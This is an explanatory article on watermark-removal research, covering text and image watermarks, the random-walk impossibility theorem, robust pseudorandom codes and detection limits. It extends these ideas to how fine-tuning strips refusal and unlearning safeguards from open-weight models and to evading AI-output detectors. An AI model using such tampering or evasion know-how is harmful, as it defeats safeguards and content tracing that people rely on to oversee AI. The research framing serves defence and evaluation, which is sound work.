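# What watermark removal research implies for safeguards that must survive adversarial editing

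## What does it mean for a watermark or a safeguard to survive an attack?

A watermark is a hidden signal that a maker puts into an object to make it recognisable later. Papermakers in the thirteenth century worked thin wire patterns into their moulds to show which mill a sheet came from, and by the eighteenth century watermarks protected currency against forgers, as Zhao, Gunn and colleagues recount in *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field. In artificial intelligence, a watermark is a hidden statistical signal in a text, an image or a model. A test called a detector, usually run with a secret key, decides whether the signal is present. Developers want watermarks mainly so that people can tell machine-made content from human work, so anyone who wants to pass off machine-made content as human has a reason to remove the watermark.

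A safeguard is a property built into a model to prevent harmful use, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the safeguard is in much the same position as a watermark, because a possible attacker has a copy of the object that contains it and can edit that copy for as long as they like. Researchers have defined fairly exactly what it means for a watermark to survive such editing, and their definitions apply to safeguards with few changes.

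### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random draw picks the next one. After "the weather today is", the draw might land on "sunny", "cold" or "mild", and any of them would do. A text watermark uses that freedom by steering the draw with a random-looking number, which the software computes from the secret key and the last few words. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the three parts of the scheme that Google uses in its Gemini models: a seed generator, a rule for sampling with the seed, and a scoring function that measures how closely the finished text follows the seeds.

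*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to work through by hand. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses the previous word to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then slightly raises the scores of the green words. The result looks like ordinary prose to a reader, but a detector with the rule can rebuild every list from the text, without running the model, and count the green words.

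Someone who writes without knowing the lists will hit green about half the time, if the two lists are equally long. For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the distance from the expected count, measured in standard deviations. Take 200 words. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green words, then z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4. Unmarked text crosses that line about 3 times in 100,000, and this figure is the false-positive rate.

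Suppose an editor who does not know the lists replaces some of the words. Each new word is green with probability one half, so on average it adds nothing to the excess over 100. The new word also seeds the list for the next word, which is then green with probability one half too. If no two replaced words are neighbours, each replacement removes the evidence at two positions. The table shows the effect on a text that starts with 130 green words and on one that starts with 160, which is about the average that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured in 200-token samples from a small model.

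| Words replaced (of 200) | Green words left, starting from 130 | z | Green words left, starting from 160 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 4.2 | 160 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 127 | 3.8 | 154 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 124 | 3.4 | 148 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 115 | 2.1 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The weaker text drops below the threshold after about six replacements, while the stronger one does so only after about fifty. Some schemes use one green list for the whole text, so a replaced word affects only its own position. With such a scheme, fifty replacements would leave the weaker text at about 3.2 instead of 2.1.

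Length and predictability also matter. At a constant share of green words, z grows with the square root of the length. "Barack" is nearly always followed by "Obama", so a watermark that forbade "Obama" there would produce bad text. Practical schemes barely change such predictable words, so a passage made mostly of them, such as a memorised quotation or a standard line of code, carries little signal.

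### Signals in images and in model weights

An image has far more room for a watermark than a sentence does, because small changes to many pixels are invisible. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name, which uses two neural networks. An encoder slightly alters a finished image, within a limit on visible difference, and a decoder detects whether the mark is present. During training, software crops, compresses, rotates or filters images between encoding and decoding, so the encoder learns to make marks that are more likely to survive everyday edits.

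The text watermark above is added by the sampling code, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete that step and recover the original model with no loss of quality. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) instead put the watermark in the weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. They add a small random amount to each bias in the last layer, which has one bias for every token in the vocabulary. This makes the model permanently a little more likely to choose some tokens and less likely to choose others. The list of random amounts is the key. A detector with access to the weights checks whether the biases still correlate with the key. A detector that has only text, about 300 tokens of it, adds up the key's entries for the distinct tokens that appear. Christ and colleagues also prove that,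 under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows, removing the watermark ruins the model.

### Safeguards and the tools that undo them

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, patch faults and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that none of these controls is dependable once the weights are public. Users can switch off any filter that ships with the model, and nobody can recall the copies, so the safeguards that remain are the ones inside the weights.

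Most of these safeguards come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small new dataset. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights in many small steps so that its outputs move closer to the examples in the dataset. Businesses fine-tune general models to answer customers or summarise contracts. In refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals. The model learns when to decline but keeps its knowledge of the subject. Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model to do badly on a chosen subject, such as making biological weapons, so that its answers would be of little use even if it didn't refuse. A developer can also filter material on that subject out of the training data from the start. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for safeguards, accordingly distinguishes refusal-based from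 ignorance-based safeguards.

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards just as well as it can add them. A user who has the weights can train the model on examples of compliance or on the missing knowledge. This is the most studied form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activity to disable a safeguard. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make the process laborious.

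### What the attacker holds

How hard removal is depends first on what the attacker has to work with.

The attacker with the least access has a single marked output, such as an essay or a picture. They can reword it, crop it or pass it through another model, but they cannot check whether the watermark is gone. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) rates attacks without this feedback as the hardest to carry out. This situation has no real counterpart for safeguards, because a single answer from a model gives an attacker nothing to tamper with.

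An attacker who can send queries has an advantage over one who can't. By querying the marked model, an attacker can collect many marked samples and may partly reconstruct the pattern from them. With access to the detector, an attacker can keep editing and testing a sample until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Zhao and colleagues add that a detector which returns a precise score helps such an attacker more than one which returns yes or no. The operator can limit the number of queries. Against a safeguarded model, an attacker can use queries to try prompts that might get past its refusals. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service. This gives customers more power than prompting does, but the company still runs the training and can screen the data.

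An attacker who holds the weights doesn't face those limits. They can inspect and retrain the model unobserved, making as many attempts as time and hardware allow. They can defeat a watermark in the sampling code immediately by leaving that code out, but they still have to find a way to remove marks and safeguards inside the weights.

### Robust, unremovable, and the removal game

A watermark is robust if it survives a stated, limited set of edits, such as the replacement of up to a tenth of the words, or ordinary image compression. The definition must specify the edits because no watermark survives all of them. Zhao and colleagues show this with an "edit" that replaces the marked text with unrelated text. A detector with a low false-positive rate will rarely flag the unrelated text, so this edit defeats it.

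The edit also defeats the attacker, who wanted that essay and now has something else. Any stronger notion of survival therefore needs a quality floor, the lowest quality at which the result is still useful to the attacker. A watermark is unremovable if no attacker in a stated class can remove it without pushing quality below that floor. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in other terms in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark "weak" if it resists a well-specified set of transformations, and "strong" if it resists every attacker with limited computing power who needs to preserve quality. Their example of a mark with no strength is a sentence at the end of a text saying that an AI wrote it, which a detector can always find but anyone can delete.

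Christ and colleagues turn the idea of an unremovable watermark into a game between two players. The defender draws a secret key *k*, takes an object (a text, an image, a set of weights) and marks it. The attacker receives the marked object, without the key, and returns an altered one, *x′*. The attacker wins if both of these hold:

Detect(k, x′) = "no watermark" and Quality(x′) ≥ floor

The watermark is unremovable against a class of attackers if each of them wins with only negligible probability.

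Christ and colleagues measure quality by how close the attacker's output is to the original, unmarked object. Zhang and colleagues instead grade the output as a response to the prompt, so the attacker does not need to preserve the meaning of the marked essay. A different essay that would earn the same grade counts as a success. This goal is easier to achieve, and arguably closer to what a cheating student cares about.

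The game for safeguards needs one substitution: "the harmful task now works" takes the place of "the mark is gone". The defender builds a safeguard into a model and publishes the weights. The attacker returns altered weights, *θ′*, and wins if

Harm(θ′) ≥ target and Ability(θ′) ≥ floor

where Harm is a score on the task that the safeguard should block and Ability is a score on ordinary, harmless work. Hossain and colleagues run essentially this game. Harm in their experiments is a score between 0 and 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers dangerous requests, and the floor allows a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They introduced the floor because tampering without one produced models that complied with everything and had lost much of the competence that would make compliance dangerous. They also concede that a real attacker might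 not need it. Someone who wants help with one narrow task may not mind if the model has become bad at history.

### Attacker, budget and floor

Under this game, a claim such as "this watermark survives" or "this safeguard is tamper-resistant" is incomplete without the attacker, the budget and the floor, because changing any of them can change whether the claim is true.

Whether a watermark survives depends partly on what the attacker knows. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 green tokens in which an attacker changes 200. If the attacker knows the lists and picks each replacement to do the most damage, 600 green tokens remain and z falls to about 6.3. Without that knowledge, the same number of changes leaves about 800 green tokens on average, and z is still near 19. To prove anything, Christ and colleagues have to assume that the attacker doesn't know enough to train an equally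 good model from scratch, because someone who did would have no need to remove the watermark. A claim that a safeguard survives attack has to exclude such attackers too.

A tampering budget can be measured in training steps, tokens of data, computing power or human effort. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use steps. They first specify an attack in full, including which weights it trains and by what rule. The recovery time is then the smallest number of updates after which the model's expected error on the attacker's dataset falls to a chosen level. A guarantee for one attack does not extend to others, and the recovery time guaranteed for a family of attacks can be no longer than that of its fastest member. The step count excludes the search for a good attack and any work on the weights before training,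 unless the claim includes them. A defence tested with a single run would look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues allow 40 trial runs for each pairing of an attack with a model and report the most harmful result that respects the floor.

SynthID-Image, by Gowal and colleagues, specifies both the attacker's access and how difficult removal should be. It calls perfect security impossible and does not promise to stop a determined attacker who has the detector's weights. It aims to make removal require too many resources to carry out at scale for an attacker who has only query access.

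Floors are the easiest of the three to overlook, because the choice of benchmark often sets them implicitly. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their floor from a 10% loss of ability to a 20% loss, the harm scores rose again, sharply for two of the smaller models.

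## Is there a proof that any watermark on an output can be removed?

A proof covers every watermarking scheme, but it rests on assumptions about what the attacker can do and how the good answers to a prompt relate to one another. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2023 for strong watermarks, which must resist every efficient attacker who preserves quality. Their attacker does not know the secret key or which scheme the developer uses. Other researchers have proved that weak watermarks, which only have to withstand a stated set of edits, exist. The two results are compatible because they assume attackers who can make different amounts of edits.

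### What the theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues allow the detector to use a secret key and to see the prompt as well as the answer. They also allow the developer to use the model's internal workings to place the watermark. If a scheme fails even with these advantages, it would also fail without them.

The proof uses a function Q(x, y) to grade the quality of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* from 0 to 1. In this version of the removal game, the attacker's answer must score at least as high as the marked answer. The theorem rests on four premises.

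One requirement is that the detector have a low false-positive rate. For any fixed answer, whoever wrote it, the chance that the detector flags it under a randomly drawn secret key must be at most a small number, ε_pos. Because the key is random, a developer can promise this without knowing how people write. A teacher who checks thousands of essays needs ε_pos to be tiny.

The attacker also needs a quality oracle, any means of judging whether an edited version is still good enough. The oracle could be a person, a second model, or the watermarked model itself. The theorem assumes a perfect oracle, although Zhang and colleagues note that the definition can allow a small loss of quality.

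The attack also needs a perturbation oracle, which makes a small random change to the output. It might replace a few neighbouring words in a text or redraw a patch of an image. It can spoil the output most of the time, as long as the chance that it preserves quality, ε_pert, stays above a fixed positive value.

The last premise is that a series of small changes can turn any good answer into any other without passing through a bad one, and that these changes don't force a fixed rhythm, such as a return to the same answer only after an even number of steps. Mathematicians call a network of answers linked in this way irreducible and aperiodic. A long random walk on it "mixes", which means that the chance of being at each answer settles to a fixed value, wherever the walk began. The premise has to hold separately at each quality level above a stated minimum, because an attacker who starts with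 an excellent answer moves only among excellent ones.

### Why an equally good answer is enough

Earlier attacks tried to reword a text while keeping its meaning. Zhang and colleagues drop that requirement, partly because they think it misdescribes what attackers want. Someone who asks for a fake news story about a certain event cares whether the story fits the request. If the attack changes a minor character's job, the story works just as well.

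The proof also needs the looser goal, which doesn't require the attacker to keep every detail of the output. A model writing a story can choose the characters' names, so a scheme could hide its signal in them, and an attacker could not remove that signal without changing the names. But the scheme can use the names only if the prompt doesn't fix them, and in that case an attacker with the looser goal can change them. The same is true of any other detail the prompt leaves open.

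Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the random-walk attack aims to preserve only quality, not meaning, and can therefore change the original content. This narrows the result for people who come to care about details they never asked for. An attacker could add such details to the prompt as extra conditions, but each condition shrinks the set of good answers and may remove some of the paths the random walk uses to move between them.

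### The walk, step by step

The attacker repeatedly makes a small random change to the current answer and uses the quality oracle to grade the result. If the grade is at least as high as the original answer's, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it. After enough rounds, the attacker submits the current answer.

Suppose a prompt has ten good answers, arranged in a ring, and the key marks two of them at random. Each answer then has a 20% chance of being marked, so ε_pos is 0.2. Say the key marked answers 1 and 2, and the model returned answer 1. Each attempted change has four equally likely results: the next answer on the ring, the previous one, the same answer again, or a spoiled answer that the attacker rejects.

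| Attempts | Chance that the current answer is marked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 21% |
| No limit | 20% |

The chance that the walk is at a marked answer falls towards 20% and stays there. By then the walk is equally likely to be at any of the ten answers, including the two marked ones, which the attacker never learned to identify.

The general argument follows the same course. The developer draws the key without reference to the attacker's editing tool, so the network of good answers and roads does not depend on the key. A long walk forgets its starting point, which was the attacker's only link to the key. The final answer is therefore almost like one that somebody wrote without any knowledge of the key, and the detector flags such answers with probability at most ε_pos. The quality checks ensure that the answer is still good. If ε_dist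 measures how far the walk is from having settled, the attack succeeds with probability at least

(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist)

and a longer walk makes ε_dist as small as the attacker likes.

In its simplest form, the theorem guarantees a success rate of only about (1 − ε_pos)/2, where ε_pos is the false-positive rate, because it requires the network to be connected only from the median quality upwards, and a marked answer may start below the median. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a tool that preserves quality half the time, the success rate is about 45%. If the network is also connected at lower quality levels, the success rate approaches 1 − ε_pos, the most that an attacker without the key can expect.

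A defender could lower the attacker's chance of success by marking more of the good answers. In the toy example, marking eight of the ten would lower it to 20%, but the detector would then flag 80% of the good answers that people write themselves.

The theorem guarantees only that this detector will not flag the edited output. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an attacker who wants deniability also needs forensic stealth, meaning that nobody can tell the edited output from an ordinary one. Even if the walk removes the watermark, the output may still contain traces of the editing tool.

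### How long the walk takes

The number of steps until the walk has settled to within ε_dist is its mixing time. Zhang and colleagues use a standard bound, which holds up to a constant factor:

t ≤ 1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π_min · ε_dist))

Here π_min is the settled probability of the least likely good answer. The number *g*, which lies between 0 and 1, is roughly the share of the gap between the current and settled probabilities that remains after each step. Formally, it is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of probabilities of moving from each answer to each other one. A network with a bottleneck, such as two large regions joined by a single connection, has *g* close to 1 and mixes slowly. If that connection disappears, *g* reaches 1 and the bound becomes infinite. When some edits spoil the answer, the attacker needs about t/ε_pert attempts to complete *t* steps.

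If every attempt counts as a step, *g* is about 0.905 in the ring, and π_min is 0.1. The bound for settling within 0.01 is then about 10.5 × 6.9, or 72 attempts. The table shows that 40 attempts already come close.

The number of good answers for a text is astronomical, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. An essay with 200 positions, each of which could take any of ten equally good words regardless of the others, has 10²⁰⁰ good versions, and the logarithm of that is about 460. If each step redraws one random position, 1 − g is 1/200 and the bound is about 93,000 steps. Real words constrain each other, so real networks may mix much more slowly. Zhang and colleagues assume good mixing for actual essays and images rather than deriving it. Their experiments, in which the walk defeated several text and image schemes, give the assumption some support.

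### Do the premises hold?

Zhang and colleagues justify the quality oracle with the heuristic that checking is easier than generating. They reason that if a model can write a good essay, it can probably recognise one, so the attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade each edit. They present this as plausible but do not prove it.

The theorem is harder to apply to computer programs. An appendix to *Disappearing Ink* (2025), "Impossibility of Impossibility", observes that a judge of code would have to decide whether a program behaves as the prompt requires. Most useful programming prompts ask for non-trivial behaviour, and no general procedure can decide such questions for all programs, so a universal quality oracle for code cannot exist. This is a sound objection to the theorem in its full generality, but it does little to help a defender, because an attacker needs to judge only one program,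 and tests may be good enough for that. *Disappearing Ink* is mainly about obfuscation, an attack that rewrites a program without changing what it does and so needs no judge of behaviour.

The perturbation oracle fails when a prompt leaves no room for variation. If someone asks for the solution to a set of linear equations in a fixed format, there is only one good answer, so the attack's random walk has no other good answer to move to. Such an output can't be watermarked either, because a scheme needs many good answers so that the key can select a small share of them, at most ε_pos. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that their premise about the perturbation oracle should hold wherever watermarking is feasible.

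That inference has a gap, because a watermark needs only many good answers, while the attack also needs paths between them. Two proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common, and every mixture of the two may be wrong. A scheme that used the key to choose between such unconnected answers would be safe from an attacker who changes a few words at a time. Zhang and colleagues reply in part that a perturbation can be more abstract than a local edit, so an attacker with a better tool could take larger steps. Good answers that no model would ever write can also disconnect the network, so they weight each answer by its probability under the model.

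They also claim more broadly that progress in AI helps the attacker. Better models make better judges and editing tools, and they follow more complicated instructions. A thought experiment illustrates the last point. Suppose a prompt has *N* good answers. The attacker adds the condition that the answer's hash must be below 2²⁵⁶/N, using a hash function that turns any text into a random-looking number between 1 and 2²⁵⁶. Each good answer meets the condition with probability 1/N, so on average one of them does. The attacker can find *N* by trial and error and vary the hash function until exactly one does. A model that follows the instructions then has only one good answer to give, so it can't embed a watermark, which requires a choice between answers.

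Zhang and colleagues stress that this is an intuition, not their attack. The models of November 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions. An AI agent that can run code can evaluate them easily, but would still have to find the one qualifying answer among *N*, and for a long essay *N* is far too large for trial and error. The thought experiment needs a model that can directly write an answer that meets such a condition. It is still a conjecture, though a reasonable one, that more capable models will favour the attacker.

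An attacker with an unmarked model as good as the marked one can use it to write the answer, and then has no watermark to remove. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) limits its attackers to weaker generators for this reason. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is interesting because its attacker can be weaker than the model under attack, and only needs to edit outputs and judge their quality.

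### Narrower proofs for images

Two results from 2023 need neither a quality oracle nor a random walk, but they cover fewer watermarks. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies regeneration, in which the attacker adds random noise to a marked image, or to a compressed representation of it, and lets a denoising model reconstruct a clean picture. The attacker works from the image alone, without querying the detector.

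Their theorem applies to marks that move the image by at most a distance Δ from the original. Let σ be the strength of the noise and *L* the factor by which the representation stretches or shrinks the mark. Then any detector with false-positive rate ε₁ misses at least this share of the marked images:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. In effect, the detector must determine which of two such curves, with centres LΔ/σ apart, produced a single number. If σ equals LΔ and the detector may flag 1% of unmarked images, it misses at least 91% of the marked ones. At half that noise, it misses at least 63%. These limits apply to every detector, because the noise has destroyed the information needed to do better.

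The guarantee requires more noise than it appears to, because Δ measures the mark's total size over the whole image, while σ is the strength of the noise in each separate value. For a mark spread evenly over 200,000 pixel values, noise with σ = Δ is about 450 times as large as the mark in any one value. Less noise is needed if it is added in a representation that shrinks the mark. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if a denoiser can restore an unmarked image at a given noise level, it restores the marked version about as well, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. Only experiments can show whether a denoiser can restore the unmarked image at the noise level needed for the guarantee.

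Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a similar limit for whole collections of images. After noise and denoising, a detector's miss rate and false-positive rate must add up to at least

1 − erf( √ᾱ · W / (2√2 · √(1 − ᾱ)) )

A detector that guesses at random has a sum of 1. ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise grows, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is how far, on average, unmarked images would have to shift for their distribution to match that of the marked ones. The bound is close to 1 for faint marks, where *W* is small, but it falls to nearly 0 for marks that change the image a lot, so it doesn't prove that those marks can be removed.

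Neither theorem therefore covers watermarks that change the content or layout of a picture. Zhao and colleagues recommend these semantic watermarks as the alternative. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) lists later designs that take this approach, including marks in the internal representation from which a diffusion model builds its image. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does cover semantic watermarks, if its premises hold for images.

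### What remains once the mark is gone

When a text has lost its watermark, or never had one, a detector can only look for differences between human and machine writing. Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well that can work. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. A coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has 1. Let TV be the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of texts. Then

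AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.875. At a TV of 0.2, it has an AUROC of 0.68. A detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of those written by students needs a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models improve. Their evidence comes from small synthetic languages and from the GPT-2 family, where larger models came closer to human text.

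This bound is a weak proof against watermarks, though people sometimes cite it as one. A watermark deliberately makes machine text different from human text, so the total variation distance between them can be close to 1, and the bound then allows near-perfect detection, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. The bound matters after a paraphraser has brought the two distributions close together again.

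Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. A social media account may have thousands of posts. If the two sources differ at all, the distance between *n* posts from one and *n* posts from the other approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. For a distance of δ between single texts and a target AUROC of ε, the number of independent samples required is of the order of

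(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.9, this comes to roughly 230 texts, ignoring constant factors. Halving δ quadruples the number. The formula agrees with the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, which covers the case *n* = 1. The reply from Chakraborty and colleagues is therefore a concern for a bot farm, which produces many texts, but mostly not for a student who hands in one essay.

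### Watermarks that provably survive bounded editing

The positive theorems start from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some of the symbols have changed. These codes usually have a visible structure, which would harm the quality of a model's output and reveal the watermark. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, constructed codes whose words look random to anyone without the key.

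A language model uses random numbers to choose each token. Christ and Gunn replace those numbers with a fresh codeword for each answer, so that each token tends to match the corresponding symbol of the codeword. The detector recovers a copy of the codeword, with errors, from the text and tries to decode it. Later edits add more errors, which the code can tolerate up to a limit. Without the key, no efficient test can tell marked text from unmarked text, even after many queries, so the mark cannot lower any quality score that a computer can calculate efficiently.

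The hidden structure is a set of secret groups of positions whose bits add up to an even number. About half of the groups have an even sum in random text, and more do in marked text. If an editor flips 10% of the bits at random, an even group of three is still even 76% of the time, but an even group of thirty is still even only 50.06% of the time, almost the same as in random text, so the groups have to be small. With such a code, Christ and Gunn's watermark survives cropping, random substitutions at any rate below one half and random deletions at any rate below one, as long as enough text is left.

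Real attackers choose their edits rather than making them at random, and several later papers address these stronger attackers. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) considers attackers who can query both the marked model and the detector. It also shows that any undetectable and robust watermark yields a pseudorandom code, so these codes are in a formal sense unavoidable. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) extends the guarantee to insertions, deletions and substitutions that the attacker chooses, but only for text with an unrealistic amount of free choice in every word.

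*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction and fixed two other faults. Small secret groups can be found by brute force. In one image scheme the groups had three members, so an attacker could test every triple and recover the key. An attacker who has the key can then erase the mark with much smaller changes. The new construction has no small groups. It takes a strong conventional code, shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position and adds noise. The detector undoes the shuffling and applies the code's ordinary decoder, which corrects any pattern of errors up to a certain number. The mark therefore survives edits to a constant share of the symbols, even if the attacker knows the key and has unlimited computing power. A developer could publish the detection key without weakening this guarantee.

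The tolerated share of edits falls quickly as the text becomes more predictable. If each token carries α bits of free choice, where one bit is a fair coin toss, the share is proportional to about α⁷, so halving α divides it by about 128. The secrecy of the code also rests on a new conjecture that the shuffled and noisy codewords look random. Christ and colleagues show that this conjecture follows from an existing one in cryptography and that it would be false in general without all three kinds of disguise.

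*High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) constructs edit-resistant codes that can carry a longer message instead of only a "marked" signal, and whose encoding procedure can be public. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness in a way that makes clear what such theorems guarantee. The attacker may query the generator and the detector, and succeeds by producing a text that the detector rejects even though it contains a long stretch close to some marked answer. The guarantee does not cover texts with no such stretch.

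### Why both kinds of theorem are true

Every guarantee in the previous section holds only if the edited output stays within a set distance of the marked one. Zhang and colleagues set no such limit, and their walk usually ends far from the marked output. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark can resist every removal strategy, so they allow the attacker only a bounded number of edits.

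The ring of ten answers shows why the bound is necessary. The more editing a mark survives, the more unmarked answers the detector has to flag. For a mark on answer 1 to survive one step, the detector must also flag answers 10 and 2, for a total of three. Surviving two steps means flagging five answers, and surviving five steps means flagging all ten.

The trade-off is much milder for long outputs. With a hidden 200-bit code, fewer than one in 100 million random strings lie within 60 flips of a given codeword, so a detector can tolerate 60 flips and still produce almost no false positives. But slightly more than half of all strings lie within 100 flips.

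Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into an exact limit in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*. If the code uses *q* different symbols, no detector with a low false-positive rate can survive the corruption of more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols in a marked string, which is one half for bits. An attacker who replaces every symbol with a random one changes a fraction 1 − 1/q of them on average and ends up with a completely random string. A robust detector would have to call that string marked, but then its false-positive rate would be high. Unlike the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, this one needs no oracles and no assumption about good answers. Francati and colleagues also give a construction that works at every corruption rate below the limit.

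The limit is measured in symbols of the hidden code, and the number of symbols changed may have little to do with what a person would notice. Francati and colleagues found that cropping and resizing an image, with no obvious visible change, flipped about half the code bits of one pseudorandom-code watermark. In a text, changing that many symbols usually means rewriting most of it. A bounded-edit guarantee can therefore be useful against people who copy a text and edit it lightly, or for keeping machine-written text out of training data, but it doesn't apply when someone has the whole text rewritten.

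## How often do real attacks remove text watermarks?

Published success rates for removing text watermarks range from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the watermarking scheme, what the attacker can query, and how strictly evaluators judge the edited text.

### A random walk on short news texts

Zhang and colleagues tested the random walk from their proof on three text watermarks. They had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, continue the first 20 tokens of a news article with 200 watermarked tokens. A smaller model then replaced short runs of words, one run at a time. The quality oracle, a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rejected replacements that made the text worse. A second tool caught errors in grammar and punctuation.

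| Type of watermark | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's verdict on quality (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the preceding words | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| One green list for the whole text | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Keyed random numbers that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged on average | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

The scheme with a single green list is proven to survive a bounded number of edits, but the walk exceeded that bound.

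Zhang and colleagues chose the number of steps so that the average text would fall below a z-score of 1.645, the threshold at which a detector wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. An average of 1.6 is barely below that threshold, so a fair number of texts probably stayed above it. Few operators could accept so many false positives, though. At the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest, most texts would have evaded detection after fewer steps, but the averages don't show exactly how many.

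GPT-4, which had no part in the attack, compared each edited text with its original twice, with the order swapped the second time because it tends to favour whichever text comes first. A strong preference for the edited text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything milder as 0. A score of −0.09 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the edited text by about nine per hundred comparisons. This scoring favours the attack, since a text that became slightly worse still scores 0. The score also averages only successful attacks, so it does not reflect how many failed.

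Zhang and colleagues checked that the editing model couldn't have written equally good articles by itself. They had it write 40 articles alone, and GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version every time. Longer texts did little to help the defender. The watermarked text's z-score before the attack kept rising with length, as the formula predicts, but its z-score after the attack levelled off.

### A harder test, with human reviewers

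In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack against a larger model and longer texts, and had people check the results. Their prompts asked for essays, stories and news articles of about 500 words. Some prompts left nearly everything open, while others specified the characters, the setting and much of the plot. Llama 3.1 wrote 270 texts using three watermarking schemes. The first was the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The second, SIR, derives its lists from the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words. The third, Adaptive, marks only the places where the model has a real choice of word. The attackers had seven editing tools, which changed anything from a single word to the whole document, and took between 100 and 1,000 steps per text.

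The theorem guarantees removal only once the walk has mixed. Nobody can compute the mixing time for a network of this size, so Harel-Canada and colleagues looked for traces of the starting point instead. They took two answers to the same prompt, attacked one of them, and asked a language model which of the two the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed completely, the model would have had to guess and would have been right half the time. Llama 3.1 identified the origin in all but 53 of 4,555 cases. GPT-4o identified it in all but four of those 53, and a third model identified it in the last four, so every text could still be traced to its starting point.

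The proof also assumes a perfect quality oracle. To test how close automatic judges come to this, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between original and edited texts and measured how well the judges reproduced them. They used the F1 score, which penalises both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected edits and is 100% for a perfect judge. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o they fine-tuned for the task, scored 77.4%. Llama 3.1, which wrote the texts, scored 66.9% even with a prompt that explained the task. This is direct evidence against the heuristic that a model that can write a good essay can also recognise one. GPT-4o was too expensive to run at every step, so the attacks used a cheaper judge with an F1 of 69.8%.

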